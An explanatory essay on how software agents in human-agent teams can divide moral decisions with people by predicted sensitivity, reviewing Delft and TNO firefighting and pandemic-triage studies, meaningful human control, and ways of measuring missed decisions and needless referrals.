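# Dividing decisions between people and autonomous agents by predicted sensitivity

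## How an agent divides decisions by predicted sensitivity

In a human-agent team, a person shares a task with a software agent, which may also control a robot, and someone has to settle which of them makes each decision. Engineers used to settle this in advance. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to 1951, when Paul Fitts and his co-authors listed the tasks that humans do better than machines and those that machines do better than humans. A fixed list works badly when the same decision can go from trivial to grave within minutes. Under dynamic task allocation, the team assigns each decision to the person or the agent while the work is under way.

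Assigning decisions to people or agents requires some measure to base the choice on. Baber and colleagues, who simulated four agents exploring a maze, propose a trust score for each team member, made up of capability, predictability and integrity. Another approach scores the decision instead of the team member. The agent predicts how morally sensitive a decision is, meaning how far it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. It keeps the decision if the score is low and hands it to a person if the score is high. Much of the research on this approach comes from Delft University of Technology and from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research.

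### The allocation rule

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) gave agents a four-step rule for dividing decisions by predicted sensitivity. The agents search a simulated burning building alongside a human supervisor.

1. The agent describes the situation as a set of features, such as the number of victims, the time left before the building collapses, and whether anyone has found the source of the fire.
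2. From these features it computes a predicted moral sensitivity, M, on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. It compares M with the allocation threshold, T.
4. If M is at or below T, the agent decides. If M is above T, it refers the decision to the person.

The person can reallocate decisions at any point, either by taking back one that the agent has kept or by giving the agent one that it has referred. The person sees the features of the situation, the options, the predicted score and the agent's allocation to help them judge when to do this. They could not change the threshold in this experiment. The researchers set it beforehand, starting from a survey of how comfortable people felt with agents making decisions.

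The score M is relevant only to who should decide. It doesn't indicate which option is right, so an agent can predict sensitivity very well and still make bad choices in the decisions it keeps.

### Moral sensitivity

An earlier paper, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), defines a situation as morally sensitive when something one does or might do can directly or indirectly affect the welfare, rights and values of someone else. Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything a fire crew does. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition, in which the moral dimensions must be important enough to warrant more involved decision-making than usual. Somebody therefore has to recognise the situation, identify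 its moral dimensions and judge how much they matter. The last judgement turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, and one way to make it is to set a threshold on a numerical score.

Risk differs from sensitivity. When van der Waa and colleagues describe their two scenarios, robotic surgery and drone surveillance, they list risk and time pressure separately from the moral values at stake. Filming a passer-by with a drone to profile him may carry only a low risk, a minor invasion of privacy, but the decision still involves a trade-off between his privacy and other people's safety. In a hypothetical opposite case, a robot that drives alone into an empty room with a failing ceiling runs a high risk of destruction but affects nobody's welfare, provided that no victim is relying on it. Risk and sensitivity overlap when the risk is to people, and Verhagen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that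 the risk of building collapse could predict sensitivity.

A decision can be morally sensitive even when the agent is sure of the facts, as when every option is terrible. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) treats the agent's confidence as something for the agent to explain to the person, and identifying moral saliency, the paper's term for sensitivity, as a separate task. In the 2025 formulas of Verhagen and colleagues, a missing fact is one of the inputs to the sensitivity score. When the choice is between searching for victims and concentrating on the fire, an unknown number of victims adds 3.74 points, one known victim adds 4.63, and the known absence of victims adds nothing. Finding a victim therefore raises the score even though it removes an uncertainty.

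These papers do not treat irreversibility as a separate quantity, and it would be a poor substitute for sensitivity. Suppose a robot permanently deletes its map of an empty corridor. The deletion is irreversible but harms no one. Suppose instead that a hospital refuses a patient an intensive care bed. It can reverse that decision an hour later, but the choice of who gets the bed first is still sensitive. An agent that routed decisions by risk, uncertainty or irreversibility would therefore refer different decisions to people than one that routed them by predicted sensitivity.

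### In, on and off the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in a robot's decisions. Verhagen and colleagues use "human in the loop" to mean that the robot needs informed human approval for every element of its behaviour, as when firefighters steer a robot by remote control. A human "on the loop" monitors the robot and steps in when necessary. When the human is "off the loop", the robot acts without an operator and also makes the moral decisions.

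The paper classes dynamic allocation by sensitivity as an on-the-loop arrangement. That fits the decisions the agent keeps, but the person makes the decisions the agent refers. The person's role therefore changes from one decision to the next, and the threshold determines what share of decisions each makes. A threshold below the lowest possible score sends every decision to the person, while one above the highest score leaves the person only supervising. If the designer then also removed the person's power to reallocate decisions, the person would be off the loop.

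None of these positions guarantees the person any real influence. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a supervisor may be present, with full authority to intervene, and still be ineffective when a system operates at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. Policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what made control meaningful, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) provided in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that having a human in the loop is not enough, since an operator's whole task might be to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They adapted a theory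 of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed the mechanism to include machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently to match if the reasons or the facts had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very accurately by looking for snow in the background. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the simpler example of a thermometer, whose mercury follows the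 temperature and ignores the humidity. For an allocation rule, tracking means that the score rises and falls with whatever makes the decision serious for the people affected. A score that followed the amount of smoke on camera might work well for months, then fail in the first grave emergency without much smoke.

**Tracing.** The system's behaviour must trace back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be operating the system when something goes wrong. A drunk driver, for example, may be in no state to answer for what he does at the wheel, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

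Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks because the same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. An allocation threshold can split understanding from responsibility in the same way. The engineer who chose the threshold knows how often the sensitivity score is wrong, but the supervisor on shift, who answers for the outcome, may never have seen an error rate.

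Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason. There are also complaints about the concept itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report the criticisms that it is ill-defined, ignores the operational context and gives designers nothing concrete to work with. Their reply is a set of four properties for designers to aim at:

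- an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which the system ought to operate;
- compatible representations, on the human and the machine side, of the task and of each other;
- responsibility in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system;
- explicit links between the agent's actions and the actions of people who know that they are responsible.

Proportionate responsibility is especially hard to achieve under a threshold rule, because the supervisor answers for decisions the agent kept, which the supervisor may have had no time to review. Verhagen and colleagues also report an argument that tracing alone should determine who is responsible, because moral reasons apply to everyone and so can't be used to identify a particular person as responsible.

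### Four team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of who does what in a team of people and agents, along with the requirements, advantages and drawbacks of that arrangement. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues drew up four such patterns for moral decisions. The patterns differ in who notices that a decision is moral and who makes it.

| Pattern | Who notices that a decision is moral | Who makes it | Main drawbacks |
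|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The person, who supervises the work as well as its moral side | The person | Overload, or drowsiness when little happens |
| Supported moral decision-making | The person, who watches only for moral sensitivity | The person, after the agent has explained the context | The explanation may bias the person |
| Coactive moral decision-making | The agent, while the person is on standby | The person, jointly with the agent | The person cannot intervene in the agent's work; the handover may take too long |
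| Autonomous moral decision-making | The agent | The agent, on values that people supplied earlier | Beyond the state of the art in 2020; human values may prove impossible to elicit adequately |

In the pattern with a human moral decision maker, the agent only has to be able to halt and resume, and needs no moral competence. The pattern therefore depends on the person's attention. As a fleet of surveillance drones grows, its operators lose track of what each drone is doing. The agents then make, by default, the decisions that the operators overlook, without any model of what is at stake. According to the paper, the person can end up as an "ethical scapegoat" if a designer applies this pattern wrongly.

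The supported pattern relieves the person of following the work itself. In an imagined case, a surgeon interrupts a robot to treat a complication. The robot has a record of what the patient said about quality of life and points out that the treatment would conflict with it, so the surgeon decides knowing this instead of acting on instinct. But the surgeon still had to notice that an interruption was needed. Under the coactive pattern, the robot would have called the surgeon in, and the surgeon could have been doing unrelated work until then. However, the person depends heavily on the agent, which decides when to call and what background to give, and helps weigh the options. The person cannot step in uninvited.

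### The threshold pattern

van der Waa and colleagues went on in 2021 to test team designs with health care professionals in a simulated pandemic, and for that purpose they divided the work more finely. Identifying a moral decision, allocating it, reallocating it and making it became separate tasks. With that division an agent can do the noticing and the allocating while a person makes the sensitive decisions and keeps the power to overrule the allocation. This is close to the coactive pattern, with the missing power to intervene put back.

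Verhagen and colleagues adapted the design for firefighting in 2024. Designers first elicit moral values from people, for instance through a questionnaire, and implement them in the robot. The robot then classifies each situation as morally sensitive or not, refers the sensitive ones to the operator and handles the rest itself. It explains its allocations, its own non-moral decisions and the moral context, and the operator can change the allocation or intervene at any time. The numerical score and its threshold were added in the 2025 experiment.

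The proposal has three requirements. The robot must be able to identify morally sensitive situations well enough, and its explanations should raise the operator's moral awareness during supervision without biasing the operator's decisions. The two requirements for explanations can conflict, because a description vivid enough to make an operator more morally aware may also push them towards one option. Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

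They also list three drawbacks. The operator does not make all decisions, interpreting the explanations and allocations takes time, and an operator with too much or too little to do may mistakenly let the robot make moral decisions. The third drawback is hard to reconcile with their claim that the operator is in control of all morally sensitive decisions, which they list as an advantage. That claim holds only if the robot never misclassifies a sensitive situation or the operator catches every such mistake.

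### Missed decisions and needless referrals

The agent can misjudge a decision's sensitivity in two ways. It may keep a decision that is in fact sensitive. If no person takes it back, the result is a missed decision, in which a machine has settled something the design reserved for a person. The agent may also hand over a decision that is not sensitive, which is a needless referral. This takes a person's time and attention, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much the person's answer is likely to add.

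To measure how well the person corrects the agent, Verhagen and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception for judging how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. It sorts cases by whether the signal was present and whether the observer responded. Here the cases are the decisions that the robot has kept, and the signal is that a kept decision is really sensitive. If the person takes such a decision back, that is a hit; if the person lets it go, a miss. Taking back a decision that was not sensitive is a false alarm, and leaving it with the robot is a correct rejection. Two ratios follow:

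- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- true discovery rate = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of the robot's wrongly kept decisions that the person catches. The true discovery rate is the share of the person's interventions that were necessary. These measures do not count needless referrals, because the robot did not keep those decisions. An agent that referred every decision would have no misses and no hit rate, and its supervisor would have to make every decision.

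Verhagen and colleagues put the proposal to a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control. Two argued that the hit rate matters for control but the true discovery rate does not, because a person who intervenes unnecessarily has at least kept awareness and responsibility. All five felt that misses due to overload indicate a lack of meaningful human control, but they wanted to know the cause of misses due to unawareness before judging them. One expert suggested that the designer may be responsible if the operator had no way to see that a situation was sensitive. The group also doubted that a single outcome is strong evidence, since a person in full control can still choose badly. The group was small, and its members disagreed about how far outcomes can count as evidence at all.

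*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a more general treatment, helps explain why the cause of a miss matters. It also describes the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, in which overseers search for cues of risk or faulty behaviour, but it distinguishes monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity, skills and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does. The count of misses includes both cues that a supervisor never saw and cues that a supervisor saw but had no time to act on. Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), which includes the firefighting studies, therefore describes an evaluation method that combines objective and subjective indicators of tracing with questions about the reasons behind the outcomes.

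The scheme is also hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing which decisions were truly sensitive, and nobody records that in a real fire. In their 2025 simulation, Verhagen and colleagues used a reference score from their survey as a stand-in for true sensitivity. With the more autonomous agent, they counted a missed intervention when a participant left the agent a decision scoring above that reference, and an inefficient intervention when a participant took over a decision scoring below it. This measures participants against the model's predictions, so a decision that the model scored wrongly is misclassified.

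### A worked example

Suppose a team faces 200 decisions in a shift, of which 40 are sensitive. The agent refers 34 of the sensitive decisions and 16 of the other 160 to the supervisor. It keeps the remaining 150, including 6 sensitive ones. The supervisor takes back 2 of those 6 and changes no other assignments, so the supervisor makes 52 decisions. The other 4 sensitive decisions stay with the agent and count as missed.

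Suppose someone raises the threshold while the situations and their scores stay the same. The 20 decisions with scores between the old and new thresholds move from the person to the agent. Of these, 9 are sensitive, and the supervisor still catches one in three of the decisions the agent wrongly keeps. All the figures are invented.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive decisions referred (of 40) | 34 | 25 |
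| Needless referrals (of 160) | 16 | 5 |
| Decisions the agent first keeps | 150 | 170 |
| Of these, sensitive | 6 | 15 |
| Hits (the person takes them back) | 2 | 5 |
| Missed decisions | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 144 | 155 |
| Hit rate | 33% | 33% |
| True discovery rate | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions the person makes | 52 | 35 |

The person's workload falls by a third, needless referrals drop from 16 to 5, and missed decisions rise from 4 to 10, but neither ratio changes. The hit rate measures the supervisor only on the errors the agent passes on, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would see no change in oversight, even though missed decisions had more than doubled.

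The relation behind the table is short. If W is the number of sensitive decisions that the agent wrongly keeps and h is the hit rate, then

missed decisions = W × (1 − h).

If the scores stay the same, raising the threshold either increases W or leaves it unchanged. To keep the number of missed decisions at 4 under the higher threshold, the supervisor would have to catch 11 of the 15, a hit rate of 73 per cent, among 170 kept decisions instead of 150. Having fewer referrals to handle could free some of the time needed. Whether people would use the time this way has to be tested, and the drawback about underload gives some reason to doubt it.

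A lower threshold can also cause misses. If 50 referrals keep the supervisor too busy to check the decisions the agent keeps, h falls to zero and the missed decisions rise from 4 to 6. So the experts' tolerance of unnecessary interventions does not carry over to needless referrals, which use up the attention the supervisor needs to catch the agent's mistakes. The lower threshold still produces fewer missed decisions in this example, 6 against 10, but a supervisor with 50 decisions to make may also make each of them less well than one with 35.

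## Triage in a simulated pandemic

Researchers at TNO built a computer simulation of a hospital emergency unit during a pandemic to study how people cope when they share moral decisions with an agent. Someone has to assign each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. The screen shows how severe the patient's symptoms are, how fit they are, and social facts such as age, profession and marital status. Patients arrive faster than beds free up, and those who wait for a decision get worse and may die. There are too few intensive care beds for everyone who is severely ill, so giving one patient the last bed means refusing it to another.

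TNO ran two experiments in this setting. The first took place in November 2020 with seven health professionals, and van der Waa and colleagues published it in 2021. The second took place in February 2021 with 21 people without medical training, when many in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. In both experiments, participants first triaged alone and then worked with a simple rule-based agent under three team designs.

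| Team design | Who triages | Who allocates the patients | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The person, with advice from the agent | Nobody, since every patient goes to the person | Every decision |
| Dynamic task allocation | The person and the agent, each for some patients | The agent in the first experiment, mainly the person in the second | The allocation |
| Supervised autonomy | The agent, following values that the person stated beforehand | Nobody, since every patient goes to the agent | Nothing during the round |

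### A referral rule built on ties

Under dynamic task allocation in the first experiment, the agent proposed which patients it would triage and which it would leave to the professional. It did not predict moral sensitivity as such. It calculated each patient's priority for care:

priority = severity of symptoms (1, 2 or 3) + adjustments for age, profession, gender and family situation (each −0.25, 0 or +0.25)

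Patients with a score of 2.5 or more went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home. The adjustments came from a questionnaire in which the professional had said, for example, whether patients under 60 should have priority. When two patients had the same score and only one bed remained, the agent referred them to the professional. It assigned all other patients itself. The researchers wrote this rule, and the professionals could not change it. However, the professionals could see the proposed allocation on the screen, ask for an explanation, and overrule it for any patient.

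A tie means that the calculation cannot separate two patients, but it does not measure how much is at stake for them. Suppose a professional has answered that people under 60, people with medical jobs, women and parents should come first. A severely ill man of 70 with no children and no medical job scores 3 − 1 = 2, so he goes to the ward. A nurse of 40, a mother with average symptoms, scores 2 + 1 = 3 and gets intensive care. The agent would make both decisions itself because the scores differ, even though the man has lost intensive care because of his age, sex, family and occupation. That is a sensitive decision by almost any definition, and it would be missed unless the professional noticed it and took it back.

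### What the professionals experienced

Four of the seven experts had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer, triaging sixteen patients per round. They thought aloud when working with the agent, then answered questionnaires that the interviewer used to start a conversation. They rated the simulation's realism at about 76 out of 100, though two found the pace of arrivals too high. The study can show how such a team goes wrong, but not how often, because it had only seven participants and they all took the designs in the same order. One expert missed the dynamic allocation round because of a technical fault, yet the published counts of how the experts coped with that round still add up to seven, so the counts are a little unreliable.

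The professionals felt in control when they could soon see the consequences of their actions. Reallocating a patient had an immediate effect, and all of them valued being able to do it. The values questionnaire also shaped what the agent did, but later and where they could not see it, and none of them experienced it as a form of control, even those who noticed that the agent was following their answers. Under supervised autonomy they did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions. Six of the seven liked this design least, and the seventh favoured it only if the person could overrule the agent. Five ranked decision support first, mainly because it let them make every decision themselves.

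Dynamic allocation gave the experts some sense of control but also made their work harder. Five found it hard to keep an overview of the patients. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because the agent could fill a bed they were counting on. The other two relied on the agent and found that this gave them more time for their own patients. Two experts left patients with the agent without reading its explanations because reading took too long, and one of them did so to get those patients care sooner. That choice is hard to fault, because delay harms patients in the simulation, but it would look the same as an oversight in a count of missed decisions.

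The agent could explain how confident it was, which features of the patient had counted, and why it preferred one option to another. The professionals seldom looked at these explanations. Under supervised autonomy one of them remarked, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several wanted pictures instead of text. Afterwards they rated the explanations moderately useful and generally thought it important to have them. They most often opened an explanation when the agent's decision differed from their own first judgement. But a person must already have looked at the patient to disagree with the agent, so explanations on request are of little use against missed decisions that nobody has noticed.

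The professionals felt most in control with decision support, but many of them took advice that differed from their opinion as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had judged the same patients with no limit on beds. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias, which would also explain why the professionals didn't make time for the explanations.

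### The experiment with lay participants

The participants in the second experiment were 27 years old on average and had a higher education but no medical background. In each round, they had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for sixteen patients. After triaging alone, they worked with the three team designs in random order.

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe dynamic task allocation in their abstract and results as the person assigning some patients to the agent. According to an appendix, the agent also handed patients back when their scores were within 0.5 of each other. When a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than the score called for, it alerted the person, who could then take over that patient. The person therefore did the main sorting, and the agent's rule corrected it in close cases, so the study is about sharing decisions rather than an agent's allocation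 threshold. The researchers chose a fixed margin of 0.5 and do not report how many patients the agent handed back or how well the participants triaged them.

Even with the wider margin, the closeness of two scores still doesn't show whether a decision is sensitive. In an example from the same appendix, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients, an unmarried male librarian aged 28 and a married female nurse aged 62, have equally severe symptoms and are equally unfit. He scores 1.2 and she scores 2.6, so the agent's rules send him home and give her a ward bed. The gap is far too large for the agent to hand them back as a close call.

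The main aim of the experiment was to find measures of meaningful human control, and the authors divided it into three components.

- **Subjective control** is the person's own sense of being in control. Participants rated their overview of the patients, the time pressure and the distribution of care, and later looked again at four of their patients and said whether they were content with the decisions.
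- **Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow guidelines that an outside authority has issued. An ambulance nurse with over twenty years' experience judged in advance which assignments would comply for each patient, and the measure was the share of decisions that did.
- **Moral control** is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values. Participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, and in which direction. The researchers then scored each decision as consistent with those values (+1), unrelated to them (0) or inconsistent with them (−1).

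The designs differed clearly in normative control. Across all rounds, only 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines, because there were too few beds to provide all the care the guidelines called for. Compliance was highest under dynamic allocation, when the person and agent divided the patients, and next highest under decision support, when the agent advised. It was lowest when the person worked alone, though not significantly lower than when the agent decided alone. More simulated patients survived under dynamic allocation and decision support than in either of the other rounds, although the researchers claim no medical validity for the survival model.

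Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the better compliance to the person having the final word, directly or through the division of patients. The experiment can't quite establish this. Each round had its own series of sixteen patients, similar but not identical to the others, so some of the difference between designs may come from the patients. Participants always worked alone first, so any gain over that round may partly come from practice. The measure of compliance is also imperfect, because the nurse judged the patients one by one, without considering how many beds were free. The researchers believe that many participants looked ahead, for example by sending a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for somebody worse off. Judged against the nurse's list, that could count as a violation even if it was the wiser choice, and it can't be confirmed from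 the data how often this happened.

Subjective control did not differ significantly between the designs, either in the questionnaire or in participants' contentment with their decisions. According to the abstract, people could nevertheless exercise more control when the agent advised or shared the work. That claim has to rest on normative control and on how people experienced the task. Under supervised autonomy, participants reported a lower moral load, meaning they spent less effort weighing moral principles, and found the task less likeable and the collaboration less believable. Several also told the experimenter that they felt less involved, so the lower moral load may not be a benefit.

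The lay participants said they had kept a fairly good overview and had not felt too much time pressure, whereas most of the professionals had said they lacked a good overview when they shared patients with the agent. Yet many of the lay participants told the experimenter that they found the task difficult, and some worried whether they had done the right thing. Perhaps people without training don't know what they are failing to keep track of, but whatever the explanation, feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control.

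The measure of moral control failed to detect any influence of participants' values on triage. The average scores were −0.02 for people working alone, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with divided patients and −0.14 with the autonomous agent. The paper's main explanation is that the questionnaire's bare questions about age or marriage prompt little reflection. This can't be the whole explanation, because the autonomous agent used the participant's answers in its calculation, so its decisions should have matched those answers however shallow they were. Either the symptoms outweighed the values in nearly every case, or the scoring method could not detect the values' influence.

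### Is sorting the cases a moral decision?

In both experiments, an agent decided for at least some patients whether a person needed to look at them. One can object that this is already a moral decision, because an agent that treats a grave case as routine deprives the patient of a doctor's judgement without any doctor having chosen to do so.

The premises for this objection come from the same group at TNO. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, define a moral decision as one that affects human values, directly or through later decisions, and they include decisions to delegate. On their account, meaningful human control requires that people can make all moral decisions and that machines make none, partly because machines cannot appreciate the emotional impact of a choice. It seems to follow that an agent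 may not decide whether a doctor or a machine triages a patient, because that is a decision to delegate and the patient's care may depend on it.

They also rule out any autonomous behaviour by a machine that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Applied strictly to the simulated hospital, this rule would stop the agent from assigning beds at all, because giving a routine patient the second-last bed narrows the doctor's options for the next difficult case. The professionals complained about this loss of options.

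van Diggelen and colleagues do not go that far themselves. Among their team design patterns is one in which the machine uses moral reasoning only to recognise that a situation is sensitive, and leaves the decision to a person. They call this a light form of moral agency and think it can help. Their definitions sit awkwardly with that pattern, but it is easy to see why they would want to keep it. If only a person may sort the cases, the person has to look at every one of them, and the agent saves much less work.

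**Values elicited beforehand.** One reply is that the agent only carries out a decision that people have already made. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to realtime control, which people exercise when the moral problem arises. In their example, a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision when they launched it. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is a harder case, because it has some freedom to interpret its orders. The triage agent's tie rule is more like the torpedo, since two scores are either equal or not and the agent has nothing to interpret. An agent that predicts sensitivity from many features of a situation is closer to the vessel.

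The TNO questionnaires asked professionals which patients deserved priority, not which decisions a person should keep. The researchers decided that themselves when they wrote the rule about ties. The professionals' answers affected which decisions went to a person only indirectly, by changing the patients' scores and therefore which patients tied. A hospital could instead ask its doctors directly which decisions a person should keep, but it would then depend on how reliable their answers were.

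*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that people's moral judgements are stable in hard cases. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs recurred in every session with only the order of presentation changed. When a pair was uncontroversial, participants in the larger study made the same choice at least 99 per cent of the time. Across both studies, participants changed their answers on controversial pairs about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Answers from a single sitting are therefore least dependable for the cases that a sorting rule is meant to find. The evidence is indirect, because participants chose who should get the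 kidney, not who should make the decision. The studies also measured the stability of individuals' choices, and the pooled judgement of many doctors might be steadier.

**The right to override.** Another reply is that the person can reverse the agent's allocation, but this works only if someone examines the patients the agent has kept, which brings back the work the agent was supposed to remove. The professionals in the first experiment could reverse allocations and liked the arrangement, but most of them tried to watch everybody and lost their overview, while others simply trusted the agent. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that a person without enough time or information is not really able to make the decision, so by their own standard an override that nobody has time to use gives no meaningful control.

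They met the same difficulty when eight soldiers tried a virtual reality search and rescue mission with robots. Some of the soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but should not add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers suggested investing in prior control. This is hard to reconcile with the triage results, because the professionals got no sense of control from stating their values in advance, and Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. To relieve overload, the suggestion would move decisions to an earlier stage, when people feel less in control and know less about the situation.

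Both replies also depend on recognising sensitive cases when they arrive. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that giving easy cases to the agent and difficult ones to the person might combine the strengths of both, but warn that telling them apart in advance may be harder than it seems. In their simulated hospital, suppose three severely ill patients arrive one after another when three intensive care beds are free, and each scores high enough for one. Each decision looks easy, so the agent can fill all three beds without alerting anyone. It alerts a person only when a fourth patient arrives and no beds are left. A doctor doesn't know who will arrive next either, but can hold a bed back. The agents in this experiment could not adapt to such a change of plan.

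People may therefore do better to set coarser limits on an agent's autonomy in advance than to have it judge the sensitivity of each case. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend restricting autonomy to specified contexts, and give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that fires on its own only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles. In the simulated hospital, treatment at home had no capacity limit, so an agent that only sent mildly ill patients home would not take a bed from anyone. It would still have to recognise mild illness correctly, and the doctor would still have to make every decision about who gets a bed.

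## How the firefighting agent predicts sensitivity

The firefighting agents that Verhagen and colleagues built for their 2025 experiment predict how morally sensitive a situation is, whereas the triage agents handed patients to a person when two scores were close, regardless of the stakes. The researchers asked people how morally sensitive they found various situations at a fire, fitted four formulas to the answers, and programmed the agents to apply the formulas during a search.

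### The robot and the simulation

The Rotterdam fire brigade already sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for its crews, for instance because the structure is unsafe. In his dissertation, Verhagen describes such robots, which carry thermal and ordinary cameras, a laser scanner, sensors for temperature and explosion danger, a fire hose and a protective water shield. Firefighters mostly steer them by remote control and use the sensor data to decide where to look for the source of the fire, how to rescue victims and whether to send people in. Steering a robot is a lot of work, and many people in rescue robotics would prefer robots that do part of the job alone.

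A robot of this kind has more freedom in the simulation. The map shows 14 offices, some of them on fire, and a safe zone where the team must bring victims. The agent can evacuate mildly injured victims itself, but only firefighters can carry the critically injured ones. The building can burn for 150 game minutes before it collapses. Each game minute lasts six seconds, so the task takes at most 15 minutes. Above the message window, the participant sees six features of the situation: the minutes left before collapse, the temperature relative to a safety threshold, the number of victims, how fast smoke is spreading, whether anyone has found the source of the fire, and how far a victim is from it.

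Four decisions come up during the task:

1. Whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fires. The team faces this four times, at intervals of 20 game minutes.
2. Whether to put out the fire or evacuate first, when the agent finds mildly injured victims in a burning office. Either choice can backfire. Iron sometimes falls from the roof and blocks the exit if the agent extinguishes first, and the fire sometimes spreads if it evacuates first.
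3. Whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire. This comes up once, after 30 minutes.
4. Whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

The experiment's two agents differ only in their allocation thresholds. Both search the nearest unexplored office next and follow firefighting guidelines as far as they can.

### From a survey to four formulas

In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues named the number of victims and the duration of the fire, along with the risk of collapse, as possible predictors of sensitivity. For the experiment, expert firefighters first picked the four features they considered most important for each decision. The researchers then wrote a survey that described two versions of each decision, with different values for some of the features. The 54 respondents rated the moral sensitivity of each situation from 0 (not sensitive) to 6 (extremely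 sensitive). They could also say which changes to the features would have made their rating much higher or lower, and they rated how comfortable they would be if the robot made the decision.

The survey produced 1,153 data points. For each decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which weights the features so that their sum is as close as possible to the ratings. The duration of the fire was not a significant predictor, so they dropped it and kept three features per formula.

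| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity, M |
|---|---|
| Keep searching or fight the fires | 0.37 + 3.74 (number of victims unknown) + 4.63 (one victim) + 4.65 (several victims) + 0.002R + 0.39 (source not found) |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | 2.20 + 0.31V − 0.41 (smoke spreads at normal speed) − 2.22 (smoke spreads slowly) + 1.73 (source not found) |
| Send firefighters to find the source | 3.58 + 2.27 (number of victims unclear) + 3.76 (one victim) + 3.26 (several victims) − 0.020R − 0.61 (temperature above the safety threshold) − 1.48 (temperature below it) |
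| Send firefighters to rescue a victim | 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91 (temperature below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (victim close to the fire source) |

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, and V is the number of victims. A term with a condition in brackets counts only when the condition holds.

In the first formula, M depends almost entirely on what the team knows about the number of victims. If the team knows that there are several, M is above 5.0 throughout the task, so both agents refer the decision to the person. If the number is unknown, M stays between 4.1 and 4.8, so the agent with a threshold of 3.5 refers the decision and the agent with a threshold of 5.0 makes it itself. Participants knew the number beforehand in one of their two tasks, so according to the formula, the threshold determined who made this decision only in the other task.

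In the formula for finding the source, M does not always rise with danger. A temperature close to the safety threshold gives a higher score than one clearly above it, and one victim gives a higher score than several. The difference for victims is small and may be noise. The difference for temperature makes sense if respondents were rating how hard the decision was, since the guidelines forbid sending anyone into a building that is clearly too hot, which leaves little to weigh up. Something similar may have happened with the choice between extinguishing and evacuating. The survey told respondents that the normal order is to extinguish first, but that evacuating first might be necessary if smoke spreads fast and nobody has found the source. Those two conditions carry the largest weights in the formula for that choice. Respondents may have recognised where the ordinary rule stops applying, or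 they may simply have followed the survey's hint.

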